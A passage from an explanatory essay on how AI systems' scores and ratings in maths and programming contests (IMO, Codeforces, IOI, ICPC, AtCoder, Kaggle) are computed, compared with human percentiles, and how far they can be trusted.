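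In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule compared the later careers of IMO contestants who had earned the same score. Those from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries, and their work received 56% fewer citations. The comparison includes only people who reached the IMO, so it doesn't measure how many talented students never got there. But if poorer countries lose this much talent among students the IMO has already identified, they probably lose more among students nobody has tested.

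How much the people missing from the olympiad should change our reading of an AI's rank depends on whether we are counting people who can beat the AI now or people who could have learned to. In 2025, 26 contestants finished ahead of the two AI systems. If national quotas and dropout meant that only a fifth of the teenagers who were that good got to the olympiad, about 130 teenagers could have beaten the systems. The fifth is a guess, and I know of no good estimate. This count leaves out gifted children who never had the training, because olympiad problems are close to impossible without practice. Their undeveloped talent matters more for claims about the limits of human ability. An AI that beats every contestant has beaten the best of those who had the chance to train, which may be well short of the best that people could do.

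### What a medal supports

A gold-level score is good evidence that a system can solve short problems and write proofs that expert graders accept. The contest allows an average of 90 minutes per problem, and the organisers know that each problem has a solution a well-prepared school student can find without university mathematics. They also state each problem exactly, which is often a large part of the work outside contests. The people the system outscored are trained teenagers, many of whom will become much better mathematicians, so the medal doesn't directly compare it with professionals. The medal also doesn't establish whether the system would succeed in research.

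Six problems are also a small sample. A system with only a 61% chance of solving each new problem would still solve all six about one time in twenty. Anthropic's 24 accepted solutions are four attempts at the same six problems, so they are weaker evidence than solutions to 24 different problems would be. Stronger evidence comes from the workflow in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, which also solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American university contest. Many of those problems are old enough that a model could have seen solutions in training, which was not possible for the IMO problems of July 2026. Together, the IMO and PutnamBench results make it very likely that the best systems can now solve nearly any problem of this kind.

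## How is an AI's contest rank or rating computed, and how far can it be trusted?

Developers usually simulate an AI's contest rank after the contest has ended, as AlphaCode's developers did. For Codeforces, they often also convert the ranks from several rounds into a rating. The arithmetic is mostly sound, but it needs inputs that nobody observed, such as how long the AI would have taken. Developers have to choose these inputs, and their choices can move a rating by hundreds of points.

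### Turning a rank into a rating

Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings. If contestants A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, then:

chance that A finishes ahead of B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

Two people with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of finishing ahead, and a lead of 200 points raises the chance to 76%.

To rate an AI, researchers look for the rating at which its rank would have been the expected result. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, a study of what can go wrong with these ratings, give the usual equation:

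m = sum over i of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Here m is the AI's rank, r_i is human i's rating before the contest, and r is the AI's unknown rating. Each term in the sum is the chance that human i finishes ahead of the AI. A higher r makes every term smaller, so at most one value of r fits, and a computer can find it by trial and error.

If five people with ratings from 1000 to 1800 enter a contest and the AI's score puts it second, we need the r that makes the sum equal 2. We start with a range of 1000 to 2000 and try the middle. At 1500 the sum is 2.05, slightly too high, so r must be above 1500. The sum is 1.04 at 1750 and 1.52 at 1625, both too low. Halving the range several more times gives 1512.

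| Human's rating | Chance of beating an AI rated 1500 | 1750 | 1625 | 1512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1800 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 1600 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 1400 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 1200 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 1000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 2.05 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 2.00 |

This rating looks too low for an AI that beat four of the five people, because the equation as printed is off by one. The sum counts the humans who finish ahead of the AI, and an AI in second place has only one person ahead of it. Setting the sum to 1 gives a more sensible rating of 1761.

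In a round with thousands of entrants, the slip barely changes the rating of an AI near the middle of the standings, but it matters at the top. A winning AI has nobody ahead of it, and no finite rating brings the expected number of people ahead down to zero. The printed equation does give a winner a rating, but that rating depends on turnout. If every rival were rated 1500, a winner would be rated 2700 against 1,000 rivals and 3100 against 10,000.

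Researchers then combine the results of several rounds. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on small language models, averages the ratings from 51 rounds. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* instead finds the single rating that best fits its model's ranks in 12 contests. OpenAI also tested this method on human contestants and recovered their known ratings, so the conversion itself is probably not a large source of error.

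Even a perfectly calculated rating measures skill only relative to the other contestants. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI use among competitive programmers, points out that ratings do not change when everyone improves by the same amount, so an AI that stayed the same while the humans improved would get a lower rating.

### Guessing how fast the AI would have been

Codeforces ranks people partly by speed, so a simulated contest needs a submission time for each solution. DeepMind ran AlphaCode on 7,500 specialised chips. In a two-hour round, it could submit one program after about 12 minutes, five more at the halfway point and the last four near the end, or sooner if it had already found enough promising candidates.

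AlphaCode's developers calculated upper and lower bounds on its rank using the smallest and largest possible time penalties, and these bounds can be very far apart in a single round. In one round, AlphaCode solved only the easiest problem, in an estimated two minutes, which put it in the top 46%. It would have been in the top 44% with no time penalty and in the top 96% with the maximum penalty. About half the field lay between these bounds, presumably because so many people solved only one problem.

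For each problem that OpenAI's o3 model solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the humans who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts, rather than a score based on o3's own time. This was cautious, since OpenAI reports that o3's real speed on a large cluster would have produced a higher rating than the published 2724.

Speed can make an AI look as if it solves harder problems than it does. An outside programmer who reconstructed the results of AlphaCode 2, DeepMind's 2023 successor to AlphaCode, found that it performed at a rating of 2196 in one round. Contestants as low as 1640 solved the same problems more slowly. A forecaster who wants to know which problems an AI can solve should look at the list of solved problems as well as the rating.

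### How much the settings move a rating

Zheng and colleagues measured how far other choices can shift a rating. They collected 37 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025, with 260 problems, and had language models write 13,691 test cases so that they could mark programs themselves. They then tested five models, including DeepSeek v3.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on eight of the contests, two from each of the four Codeforces divisions. (Division 1 is for the strongest contestants and Division 4 for beginners.)

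The first experiment varied the order of submissions. If a model writes several programs for a problem and only some are correct, submitting a wrong one first lowers its score. Switching from the best order to the worst changed one model's rating in one contest by 394 points. The usual effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it averaged 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

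The choice of division mattered more. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 but only 948 in Division 4, although the Division 4 problems are the easiest. One likely reason is that many people solve nearly all the problems in an easy round, so a single failure or a few penalties lower a contestant's rank by many places. The researchers also assumed the worst submission order in this experiment.

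Hard rounds cause a different problem, because models that solve nothing may all receive the same minimum rating. MiniMax-M2, another of the five models, averaged 2054 in its two Division 1 contests with a standard deviation of 1352, which implies scores of about 3010 and 1098. DeepSeek v3.1 also scored 1098 in a Division 1 contest, so both models probably solved nothing in the contests where they got that score. A contest measures an AI well only if some of its problems are near the limit of the AI's ability.

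The researchers ran each model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average ratings for the three runs were 1832, 1503 and 1483, a range of 349 points. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points and would move an eight-contest average by about 170.

These figures are close to worst cases, because most developers use more than two contests per division and many average over several runs. But published ratings can still differ widely. DeepSeek's model R1 had a reported rating of 2,029 when it was released, and a later DeepSeek report gave 1,530 for the same version. On the scale OpenAI used for its own models, that is a fall from roughly the 95th percentile of active users to the 80th. Zheng and colleagues could not tell which settings had caused it, because reports like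 these often leave the settings out.

### Submissions, copies and computing power

An AI's contest rank can depend as much on the submission rules as on the model. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. It was allowed up to 50 submissions per problem, which it chose from 10,000 candidate programs. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold cutoff of about 360 and at about the 91st percentile.

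So o1-ioi could write gold-medal programs, but it often failed to select them for submission. With 10,000 submissions, the olympiad's marking system identified them instead. OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 396 points on the same problems within the limit of 50 submissions, choosing from about 1,000 programs per problem.

o3's Codeforces rating depends on the same selection step. OpenAI generated 1,162 programs for each problem, ranked them with a scoring function that o3 had learned, and allowed ten submissions. On one problem, which Codeforces rates at 2800, only nine of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have had an 8% chance of including a correct program, but the one o3 ranked first was correct. Across the 12 contests, o3 solved eleven problems on which random picks would have failed more often than not. The rating of 2724 therefore reflects the model combined with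 a large amount of computing and a good way of choosing among answers, so a user who asks the same model for a single answer should expect weaker performance.

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, written after AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), argues that comparing these scores with human scores isn't entirely fair. Generating several solutions and submitting the best is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the best paper. Human scores would probably rise too if the rules allowed that.

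Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles and a former IMO gold medallist, made a broader version of this argument on Mastodon in July 2025. He imagined a team leader who gives six students days instead of hours, lets them use computers and textbooks, has them work together on each problem, and submits only their best answer. Students who would not win bronze under the normal rules might then reach gold. Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI results with each other, or with human results, unless someone other than the competitors has set the test conditions.

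One could reply that these resources are part of what an AI can do. A company can run a thousand copies of a model, which is impossible with a gifted student. OpenAI calls parallel thinking an "innate advantage" of models. A company that wants to know whether an AI can fix a fault in its software by tomorrow has no reason to care how many copies it takes, provided it can afford them.

This reply is persuasive for computing power, as long as the developer reports how much the AI used. It is weaker for extra submissions, because each one brings back information from the judge. Outside a contest, an AI gets similar help only where its answers can be checked reliably. That is possible in some work, such as breaking into a computer, where the attacker can see whether an attack has succeeded, but much less so in work such as legal advice.

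Access to tools also affects whether a comparison with humans is fair. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports its model's Codeforces results with and without the ability to run Python programs. Codeforces contestants can run programs on their own computers, so this ability gives the model nothing that they lack. It would be a large advantage at the IMO, where students can't even use a calculator.

### Entering live or simulating afterwards

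When an AI enters a contest live, its developers have fewer choices to make, because the problems are new and the AI competes in real time under limits set by the organisers. So o1-ioi's live 49th percentile is in some ways better evidence than its simulated 98th percentile on Codeforces. But luck affects the result of a single live contest much more than that of a simulation, which can cover dozens of contests.

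A simulation can also use information that was unavailable during the contest. For Codeforces problems with several valid answers, AlphaCode's developers replaced the official example answers with the ones that human solutions usually gave. This made it easier for AlphaCode to discard bad programs. The change affected about five of the 23 problems that the system solved in at least one of its three test runs.

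A more common worry is that the model saw the problems during training. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which several AI agents plan, write and attack programs together. It reports ratings above 3000 with this system and between 2700 and 2850 for the same models without it. It describes its 12 contests, rounds 952 to 963, as taking place after the models' training data ended, but they must have taken place in mid-2024, because OpenAI's list of test contests dates round 942 to April 2024 and round 969 to August 2024. The models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026, and their training data very probably extend past that summer. The ratings could therefore be too high, though the comparison between the two set-ups may still be useful, since both used the same models.

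Even when an AI enters a contest live, the conditions can be disputed. Comparing Google's 2025 IMO system with the previous year's, the software developer Simon Willison notes that it worked within the students' time limit and did not need the problems translated by hand. He also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describing the result as officially graded. *IMO 2025* (2025), a first-hand account of that year's olympiad, objects to such claims. It argues that consulting a few individual graders is very different from marking through the olympiad's full official process, and that an arbiter outside the AI companies should set and publish the conditions. The dispute is about procedure, and neither side says the proofs were wrong.

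### Reporting only the good contests

Developers can also raise a rating by choosing which contests to report. The programmer who reconstructed AlphaCode 2's results found its test accounts on Codeforces and read their submissions. The overall estimate, a rating of about 1650, roughly agreed with DeepMind's claim that the system had reached the 85th percentile. But the choice of contests looked odd. The 12 contests were not consecutive, and the newest was from June 2023, although the tests took place that October and November. Partway through one contest, the organisers announced that it would not count towards ratings. Many contestants probably stopped then, leaving low scores that were easy to beat.

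None of this shows that DeepMind chose contests to flatter its system, but outsiders cannot rule out a biased choice unless the developer explains how it picked them. The unrated round alone could not have made much difference, since adding 600 points to AlphaCode 2's rating in that contest would raise the average over 12 contests by only 50.

The potential bias is large because an AI's results vary widely between rounds. One model in *Nemotron-Cascade* performed at above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems in eight attempts at each. Suppose a model's rating in a single round varies around its true level with a standard deviation of 400 points, which is consistent with such a spread over 51 rounds. A developer who published only the better half of the rounds would overstate the rating by about 320 points. With milder selection, such as trying five different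 sets of 12 rounds and publishing the best set, the rating would be about 130 points too high on average.

Under the same assumption, an honest rating would have a standard error of roughly 115 points if averaged over 12 rounds, and 56 if averaged over 51. So if one company's model leads another's by 100 points, and each was tested on its own dozen rounds, the lead is weak evidence that the first model is better. The 1,051-point gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3 is far too large for this error to explain.

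Some developers have given readers less reason to suspect that they picked favorable contests. OpenAI used every Division 1 contest it could obtain that was held after o3's training data ended, except one with a problem that was difficult to grade. *Nemotron-Cascade* lists the result of every round, including the poor ones.

Selection is harder to detect when an AI enters live, because a company can keep quiet about an entry that went badly. Tao's imaginary team leader does the same, quietly withdrawing the team if the students do poorly. OpenAI ran its own evaluation at the 2025 IMO and announced the score only after three former medallists agreed on it, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have hidden a poor result, but few people outside the company would have known about one. Contest organisers could solve this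 by publishing a list of AI entrants before the contest starts.

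## How far apart in skill are the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles?

Among regular Codeforces contestants, the 90th percentile is a rating of roughly 1700, the 99th is 2350 and the 99.9th is 2900. A contestant at the 99th percentile should finish ahead of one at the 90th about 98% of the time, and one at the 99.9th should finish ahead of one at the 99th about 96% of the time. The 0.9 percentile points between the 99th and 99.9th therefore cover nearly as much skill as the nine points between the 90th and 99th.

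### Where the contestants are

Most of these estimates come from a count of ratings that a Codeforces user, 123gjweq2, posted in 2024. The count covers 89,352 people who had competed in the previous six months and entered at least six contests. Their median rating was 1143. A rating of 1900 was at the 94th percentile, 2400 at the 99.2nd and 3000 at the 99.93rd.

The ratings below for the 99th and 99.9th percentiles are interpolated between those points, assuming that the share of people ahead shrinks by a constant factor with each extra rating point. The 90th is interpolated the same way from percentiles that OpenAI gives for its own models. The last row uses an undated list in *Codeforces rating distribution*, in which the tenth-best user has a rating of 3376.

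| Percentile | Users ahead, out of 89,352 | Approximate rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50th | 44,676 | 1143 |
| 90th | 8,935 | 1700 |
| 99th | 894 | 2350 |
| 99.9th | 89 | 2900 |
| 99.99th | 9 | 3400 |

From the 90th percentile upwards, getting past nine-tenths of the people still ahead takes about 500 to 650 rating points each time.

Percentiles don't show this because they depend on how many people someone outranks, and most people are near the middle. Improving from a rating of 1100 to 1200 takes someone past nearly 8,000 of the users in this count, while improving from 2800 to 2900 takes them past fewer than 50, although both gain the same advantage over their former selves.

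A bell curve fits the top of this distribution badly. The ratings have a mean of 1205 and a standard deviation of 378. If they followed a bell curve, the 99.9th percentile would be about 2370, and we would expect nobody in a group of this size to reach 3000, but about 60 people had. A forecaster who knows only the mean and standard deviation will therefore tend to underestimate how far ahead the best people are.

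### GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI's 2024 results show that percentiles can be a misleading measure of progress. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives simulated Codeforces ratings for five systems, from GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, to an early version of o3. The chances below come from the Elo formula as Zheng and colleagues state it.

| System | Rating | Gain | Chance of beating the previous system | Percentile, according to OpenAI |
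| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 808 | | | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 450 | 93% | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 415 | 92% | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 2214 | 541 | 96% | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 510 | 95% | 99.8th |

The last step raised the AI's rating slightly more than the first did, but it gained less than two percentile points, while the first gained 51. A plot of the percentiles would therefore show a large jump followed by a plateau. Near the top, the share of users ahead of the AI is more informative than the percentile. That share fell from 89% to 38% in the first step and from 2% to 0.2% in the last.

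The step from o1 to o1-ioi shows the same distortion on a smaller scale. Further training on programming problems raised the rating by 134 points, from 1673 to 1807. OpenAI then added a filter based on the example tests, like AlphaCode's, which raised it by another 285 points, and the rest of the selection procedure added 122. The filter added more than twice as many rating points as the training, but it raised the system's percentile by only three points, compared with four for the training.

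A contestant's rating also indicates which problems they are likely to solve. Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating, set so that a contestant with the same rating has about an even chance of solving it. The easiest problems are rated 800, which was roughly GPT-4o's level, so it would be expected to solve about half of them. Across OpenAI's 12 test contests, o3 solved 13 of the 18 problems rated from 2500 to 2900, and 3 of the 24 rated 3000 or higher. The best human contestants were still clearly ahead, and some solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

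### One rating, several percentiles

The percentile for a given rating depends on whose ratings are counted. OpenAI puts GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, but the November 2024 table in *CodeElo* puts a rating of 806 at the 31st. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 was at the 72nd percentile in December 2021 and would be at about the 62nd in *CodeElo*'s table.

None of the sources fully explains these differences. OpenAI compared its models with a "global leaderboard of active participants" but did not define "active". *CodeElo* says its table covers all human participants and is based on public ratings, and it mentions no requirement that they had competed recently. Codeforces lets programmers download either a list of users who competed in the past month or a list of everyone who has ever entered a rated contest, so *CodeElo*'s table could cover everyone on the second list.

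The way Codeforces treats new accounts probably explains much of the gap at the bottom. Under a change that MikeMirzayanov announced in 2020, the site calculates a newcomer's results from a starting rating of 1400 but displays a rating of 0. It adds the missing 1,400 points to the displayed rating over the first six contests, starting with 500. Someone who enters once, does badly and loses 130 points will have a displayed rating of 370. Before the change, newcomers started at 1500, so the same loss would have left them at 1370.

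*CodeElo*'s table has clusters of users near both of those numbers. About 13% of users have ratings between 348 and 437, and there is a smaller cluster just below 1400, where three percentiles fall between 1365 and 1382. It looks as though many people entered one contest, scored little and never came back, and their ratings differ by about 1,000 points depending on when they joined. If so, the table includes accounts that have been dormant for years.

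OpenAI's list seems to be closer to 123gjweq2's, which leaves out anyone with fewer than six contests. OpenAI's percentiles imply that a rating of 1900 is at about the 94th percentile, which matches 123gjweq2's figure. OpenAI also says that o3 would be among the top 200 active participants. If the 99.8th percentile is about 200th place, OpenAI's list has about 100,000 people, close to the 89,352 on 123gjweq2's. Leaving out beginners would explain why GPT-4o ranks above so few people.

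AlphaCode's fall from the 72nd percentile to the 62nd may have a similar cause. Li and colleagues compared it with recent users, including newcomers whose displayed ratings were still artificially low. *CodeElo*'s table probably adds dormant accounts rated just below 1400, which rank above AlphaCode. But the population of Codeforces also changed in those three years, and we can't separate the two effects using the published figures.

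Small disagreements about percentiles matter more near the top. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026), which rates language models in a similar way, puts a rating of 2700 above about 99.9% of competitors. OpenAI puts 2724 above 99.8%, which leaves about twice the share of competitors ahead (0.2% rather than 0.1%). Ratings are safer than percentiles for comparing two models, provided that the developers calculated the ratings in the same way.

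### When the AI comes first

An AI that beats everyone is at the 100th percentile, whether it wins narrowly or easily. By 2026, AI systems had beaten everyone in several of the hardest programming contests, so we need other details to judge how strong they are.

The first was the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university teams. Each team of three shares one computer and has five hours to solve 12 problems. Teams rank by problems solved, with ties broken by time and failed attempts, and the top four win gold. OpenAI's system solved all 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The best human team solved 11. Google's Gemini solved 10, including one that no human team solved.

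OpenAI beat the best human team by only one problem, but it solved all 12, so its lead could not have been larger. GPT-5, which was already available to the public, produced correct answers to 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. Without the experimental model, OpenAI would have tied the best human team before time and failed attempts were counted.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals are a better test of the very top, because AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites only a dozen of the world's best competitors to each division. In the heuristic division, contestants improve a program for a task with no perfect answer. In the algorithm division, they look for exact and efficient solutions to mathematically difficult problems.

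In 2025 an OpenAI model led the heuristic division for most of the ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. It beat 11 of the 12 finalists, which put it at the 92nd percentile of a very strong pool. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

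In July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which it also sponsored. The human finalists still had good reasons to try hard. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* offered 1,000,000 yen for first place and another 600,000 yen if the winner also beat the AI.

Winning is weaker evidence of skill when the field is this small. A system as good as the average finalist would come first out of 13 by luck about one time in 13, and would win both divisions about one time in 169. The way OpenAI's system won makes luck a much less likely explanation.

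The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reported that the system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. None of the finalists solved problem C or problem E. The best human seems to have solved the other three, so the system's 4,000-point lead probably came entirely from C and E. If the system had solved only the other three, a few minutes faster than the best human, it would still have come first, but we would have much less reason to think that it could do anything the finalists could not.

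The unsolved problems show only what the finalists did not manage within the time limit, which was seven hours for five problems. The people who set a contest normally know how to solve everything in it, and with another day, some of the finalists might have solved C or E too.

The time the AI took also helps show how capable it is. In OpenAI's tests on earlier contests, the system usually solved everything within an hour, so those contests were too easy to show its limit. At the 2026 final, it had not solved problems D and E after two hours. It solved D after about three hours and E later. These problems were probably close to the limit of what it could do in the time, so the contest measured its ability better than an easy win would have. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the company's systems could not have solved most of the problems.

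The heuristic division has no solved problems to count, and a score that is 10% higher might take an extra hour's work or an extra month's. Psyho suggested measuring the gap in time, which is more useful. He guessed that the human contestants would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, although he stressed that this was very hard to predict. The contest lasted two days, with a break overnight, so if he is right, catching up would have taken them longer than the contest itself.

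About a month later, Nvidia ran a system on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) during the contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human scored 498.27, and the cutoff for gold was 361.12. The system had the same time limits and 50 submissions per problem as the students, and no internet access, but the organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the official results.

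The AI's lead of 37 points is less secure than OpenAI's at AtCoder. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran a more general version of their system five times on the same problems. It scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with a mean of about 522, so it usually beat the best student but would have come second in its worst run. Neither the AI nor the students reached the maximum score at the 2026 IOI, so the contest could still measure the gap between them. The ICPC could not do this for OpenAI's system, which got a perfect score.

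Nvidia's score also required a lot of computing power, with up to 760 of its GB300 processors running at once. In each of the first four rounds, the system wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted ten, and used their scores to guide the next round. It wrote 1,000 in the last round. Ficek and colleagues describe the comparison as having equal time and submission limits but unequal resources. A single attempt by the version they used in the live contest scored about 53% on the previous year's problems, below that year's gold cutoff of 73%.

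### How fast AI crossed the human range

OpenAI's best reported result rose from the 11th percentile to the 99.8th, or by 1,916 rating points, in the seven months between the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and the announcement of o3 that December. Such a fast rise might suggest that the difference between a weak human contestant and an excellent one is small by the standards of AI progress.

But GPT-4o is a poor starting point because it was not the best AI at programming contests when it came out. AlphaCode had already reached a rating of 1238 on contests from December 2021 by searching through huge numbers of candidate programs, which GPT-4o did not do by default. The best systems therefore took about three years to go from 1238 to o3's 2724, gaining roughly 40 points a month on average.

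AI took longer to get through the top of the human range than the percentiles suggest. In late 2024, only 0.2% of active Codeforces users were rated above o3, but the best of them had a rating of 4009, almost 1,300 points higher than o3's. Nineteen months later, OpenAI's system beat a dozen of the world's best competitors in the algorithm division at AtCoder. If it was about as good as the top Codeforces user by then, the best systems had gained nearly 70 points a month since o3. This figure is rough, since AtCoder and Codeforces set different kinds of problems and the system may have passed the best humans earlier or by a wide margin. Still, progress shows no sign of having slowed as AI approached the best humans, although its percentile could hardly rise any further.

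Results at the IOI, where the contestants are very strong, are consistent with this. OpenAI's system rose from the 49th percentile in 2024 to the 98th in 2025, when only five contestants beat it. Nvidia's system outscored everyone in 2026.

The range of human skill is very wide if we measure it by who beats whom, but much narrower if we measure it by how long AI took to cross it. About 2,900 rating points separate the median regular contestant from the best. That is more than six times the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview, and with a gap of that size between two contestants, the stronger one would finish ahead about 93% of the time. AI went from AlphaCode's rating of 1238 to first place at AtCoder in about four and a half years.

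With AlphaCode's method, crossing the range of human skill would have seemed to require an enormous amount of computing power. When Li and colleagues let their best system generate a thousand times as many programs per problem, the share of problems it solved rose only from 21% to 34%. At that rate, generating more programs would not have been a practical way to match the best humans. Later developers matched them largely by training models to reason through a problem before answering, so an estimate based on scaling up AlphaCode would have been far too pessimistic.

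The full Codeforces scale covers only part of the human range. Nearly everyone on it can write a working program, which most adults can't. AI had gone from no ability to the bottom of the scale before OpenAI's series began. The contests also suit AI training unusually well, because a computer can check every answer and developers have many thousands of old problems to train models on. AI may therefore take longer to get from average to best in work where answers are harder to check.

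## How hard do Kaggle entrants try, and what does a Kaggle medal measure?

In a Kaggle competition that lasts three months and allows five uploads a day, one team can make about 450 uploads while another makes only one, on the first evening. Each counts as one entrant, so a Kaggle percentile depends heavily on how many teams kept working.

The most serious entries are very large. In a March 2026 competition to predict which telecom customers would leave, the winning entry combined 150 models chosen from 850, according to the winner's account on the blog of the chipmaker NVIDIA. At the other extreme, an entrant can copy someone else's code. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Kaggle, explain in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that competitions encourage and often require people to share code. Much of this code is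 in notebooks, web pages that anyone can copy and run. In the anecdotal account *im a kaggle grandmaster*, richolson, a prolific sharer of code, recommends taking someone else's work and improving it.

Teams that upload the output of the same notebook get the same score. If 300 teams do so, anyone who improves the notebook slightly will overtake all of them, so a small difference in skill can produce a large difference in rank.

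Good figures on how much work the typical team does are hard to find, but there is indirect evidence. *AgentGA* (2026), which tests a system for improving AI-written solutions, reports that AutoGluon, a program that automatically trains and combines standard prediction models, beat an average of 58% of human entrants across 16 competitions. So someone who only ran AutoGluon would usually have finished in the top half. However, some of those entrants may have competed before AutoGluon existed, and a similar tool, H2O AutoML, beat only 35% in figures that *AgentGA* quotes from other researchers.

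Suppose 40% of the entrants barely tried and AutoGluon beat all of them. Beating 58% of the whole field would then mean beating only 30% of the rest, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. The 40% is invented, but the example shows how a result can be above the median for the whole field and well below the median for the teams that tried.

An agent's percentile also depends on which competitions are chosen. The developers of AIDE, an agent built for Kaggle, claimed that it beat more than half of human competitors in the competitions they used. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available at the time would have passed the median in only about 10% of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench, and concluded that these competitions were harder than the ones used for AIDE. Prizes in the 75 competitions averaged $25,974, which may also have led more people to try hard.

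### Why a strong rival discourages some people and spurs others

A simple model from economics shows how rivals affect effort. Two people compete for one prize, and each decides how much effort to spend. One is a times as productive as the other, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total output. If both choose the effort that is best for them given what the other does, they spend the same amount:

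effort = value of the prize × a ÷ (1 + a)²

Two equally productive people each put in effort worth 25% of the prize's value. That falls to 16% each if one is four times as productive as the other, and to 9% each if one is nine times as productive. Both try less because the weaker person has little chance of winning and the stronger one can win without trying very hard.

So a new rival can raise one contestant's effort and lower another's. A strong contestant who has been facing someone a quarter as productive will work harder if an equal arrives, but a contestant who has been facing an equal will work less hard if the new opponent is nine times as productive.

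A Kaggle competition has many more contestants and several medals, but the incentives near each medal line should be similar. The public leaderboard shows teams roughly how far they are from a medal, so teams near the top have good reason to keep going, while those far below the line have little. The middle of the standings therefore probably includes many people who could have done much better. Sculley and colleagues observe that status and recognition often motivate competitors more than prizes do.

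### Medal lines and crowded scores

This table applies Kaggle's medal thresholds, as Chan and colleagues recorded them, to competitions of five sizes.

| Teams | Last bronze place | Last silver place | Last gold place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 36th (40%) | 18th (20%) | 9th (10%) |
| 200 | 80th (40%) | 40th (20%) | 10th (5%) |
| 500 | 100th (20%) | 50th (10%) | 11th (2.2%) |
| 1,000 | 100th (10%) | 50th (5%) | 12th (1.2%) |
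| 5,000 | 500th (10%) | 250th (5%) | 20th (0.4%) |

A gold medal among 5,000 teams is 25 times as selective as one among 90, and real competitions cover most of this range. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of AI agents that run their own experiments, lists one competition where gold went to the top 5 of 50 teams and another where it went to the top 16 of 3,330.

Casual entrants make bronze much easier to win in a large competition, but they have a much smaller effect on gold. Suppose 2,000 teams work seriously and 3,000 more make a quick attempt and finish below all of them. The number of teams that win at least a bronze rises from 200 to 500, or from a tenth of the serious teams to a quarter. The number of golds rises from 14 to 20.

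Scores near a medal cutoff can be extremely close. In a competition to find cactuses in aerial photographs, 150 teams shared a perfect score of 1.0, according to *MLE-World* (2026). A score of 0.99996 beat 87.7% of entrants but won no medal. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random photograph with a cactus above a random photograph without one, so that submission misranked only about one pair in 25,000.

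The same thing can happen well below a perfect score. In a competition on diagnosing eye disease, an agent called MARS was stuck at 0.9194 for several hours when a silver medal required 0.9196. In three of the 75 MLE-bench competitions, the top and median scores differ very little.

A medal is also a poor measure of how good the predictions are. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* compares gold-medal scores with those of a do-nothing entry and a perfect one. In one competition with 1,152 teams, the gold threshold was 99.65% of the way from the do-nothing score to the perfect score. It was only 10% of the way in another competition, where entrants predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Human preferences are hard to predict, so even the winners' predictions were not very accurate.

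Because of these cutoffs, medals and percentiles can rank two agents in opposite orders. *MLE-World* compared several versions of an agent, and the basic version won gold in 11.8% of its runs, twice the rate of a version called Fusion. But Fusion's average percentile was about ten points higher, partly because it produced a valid submission more often. Each run changed the gold rate by two percentage points, so the basic version won only about six golds and Fusion about three. Percentiles are better for comparing agents like these because they also count improvements that don't cross a medal cutoff.

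### How MLE-bench awards medals to an AI

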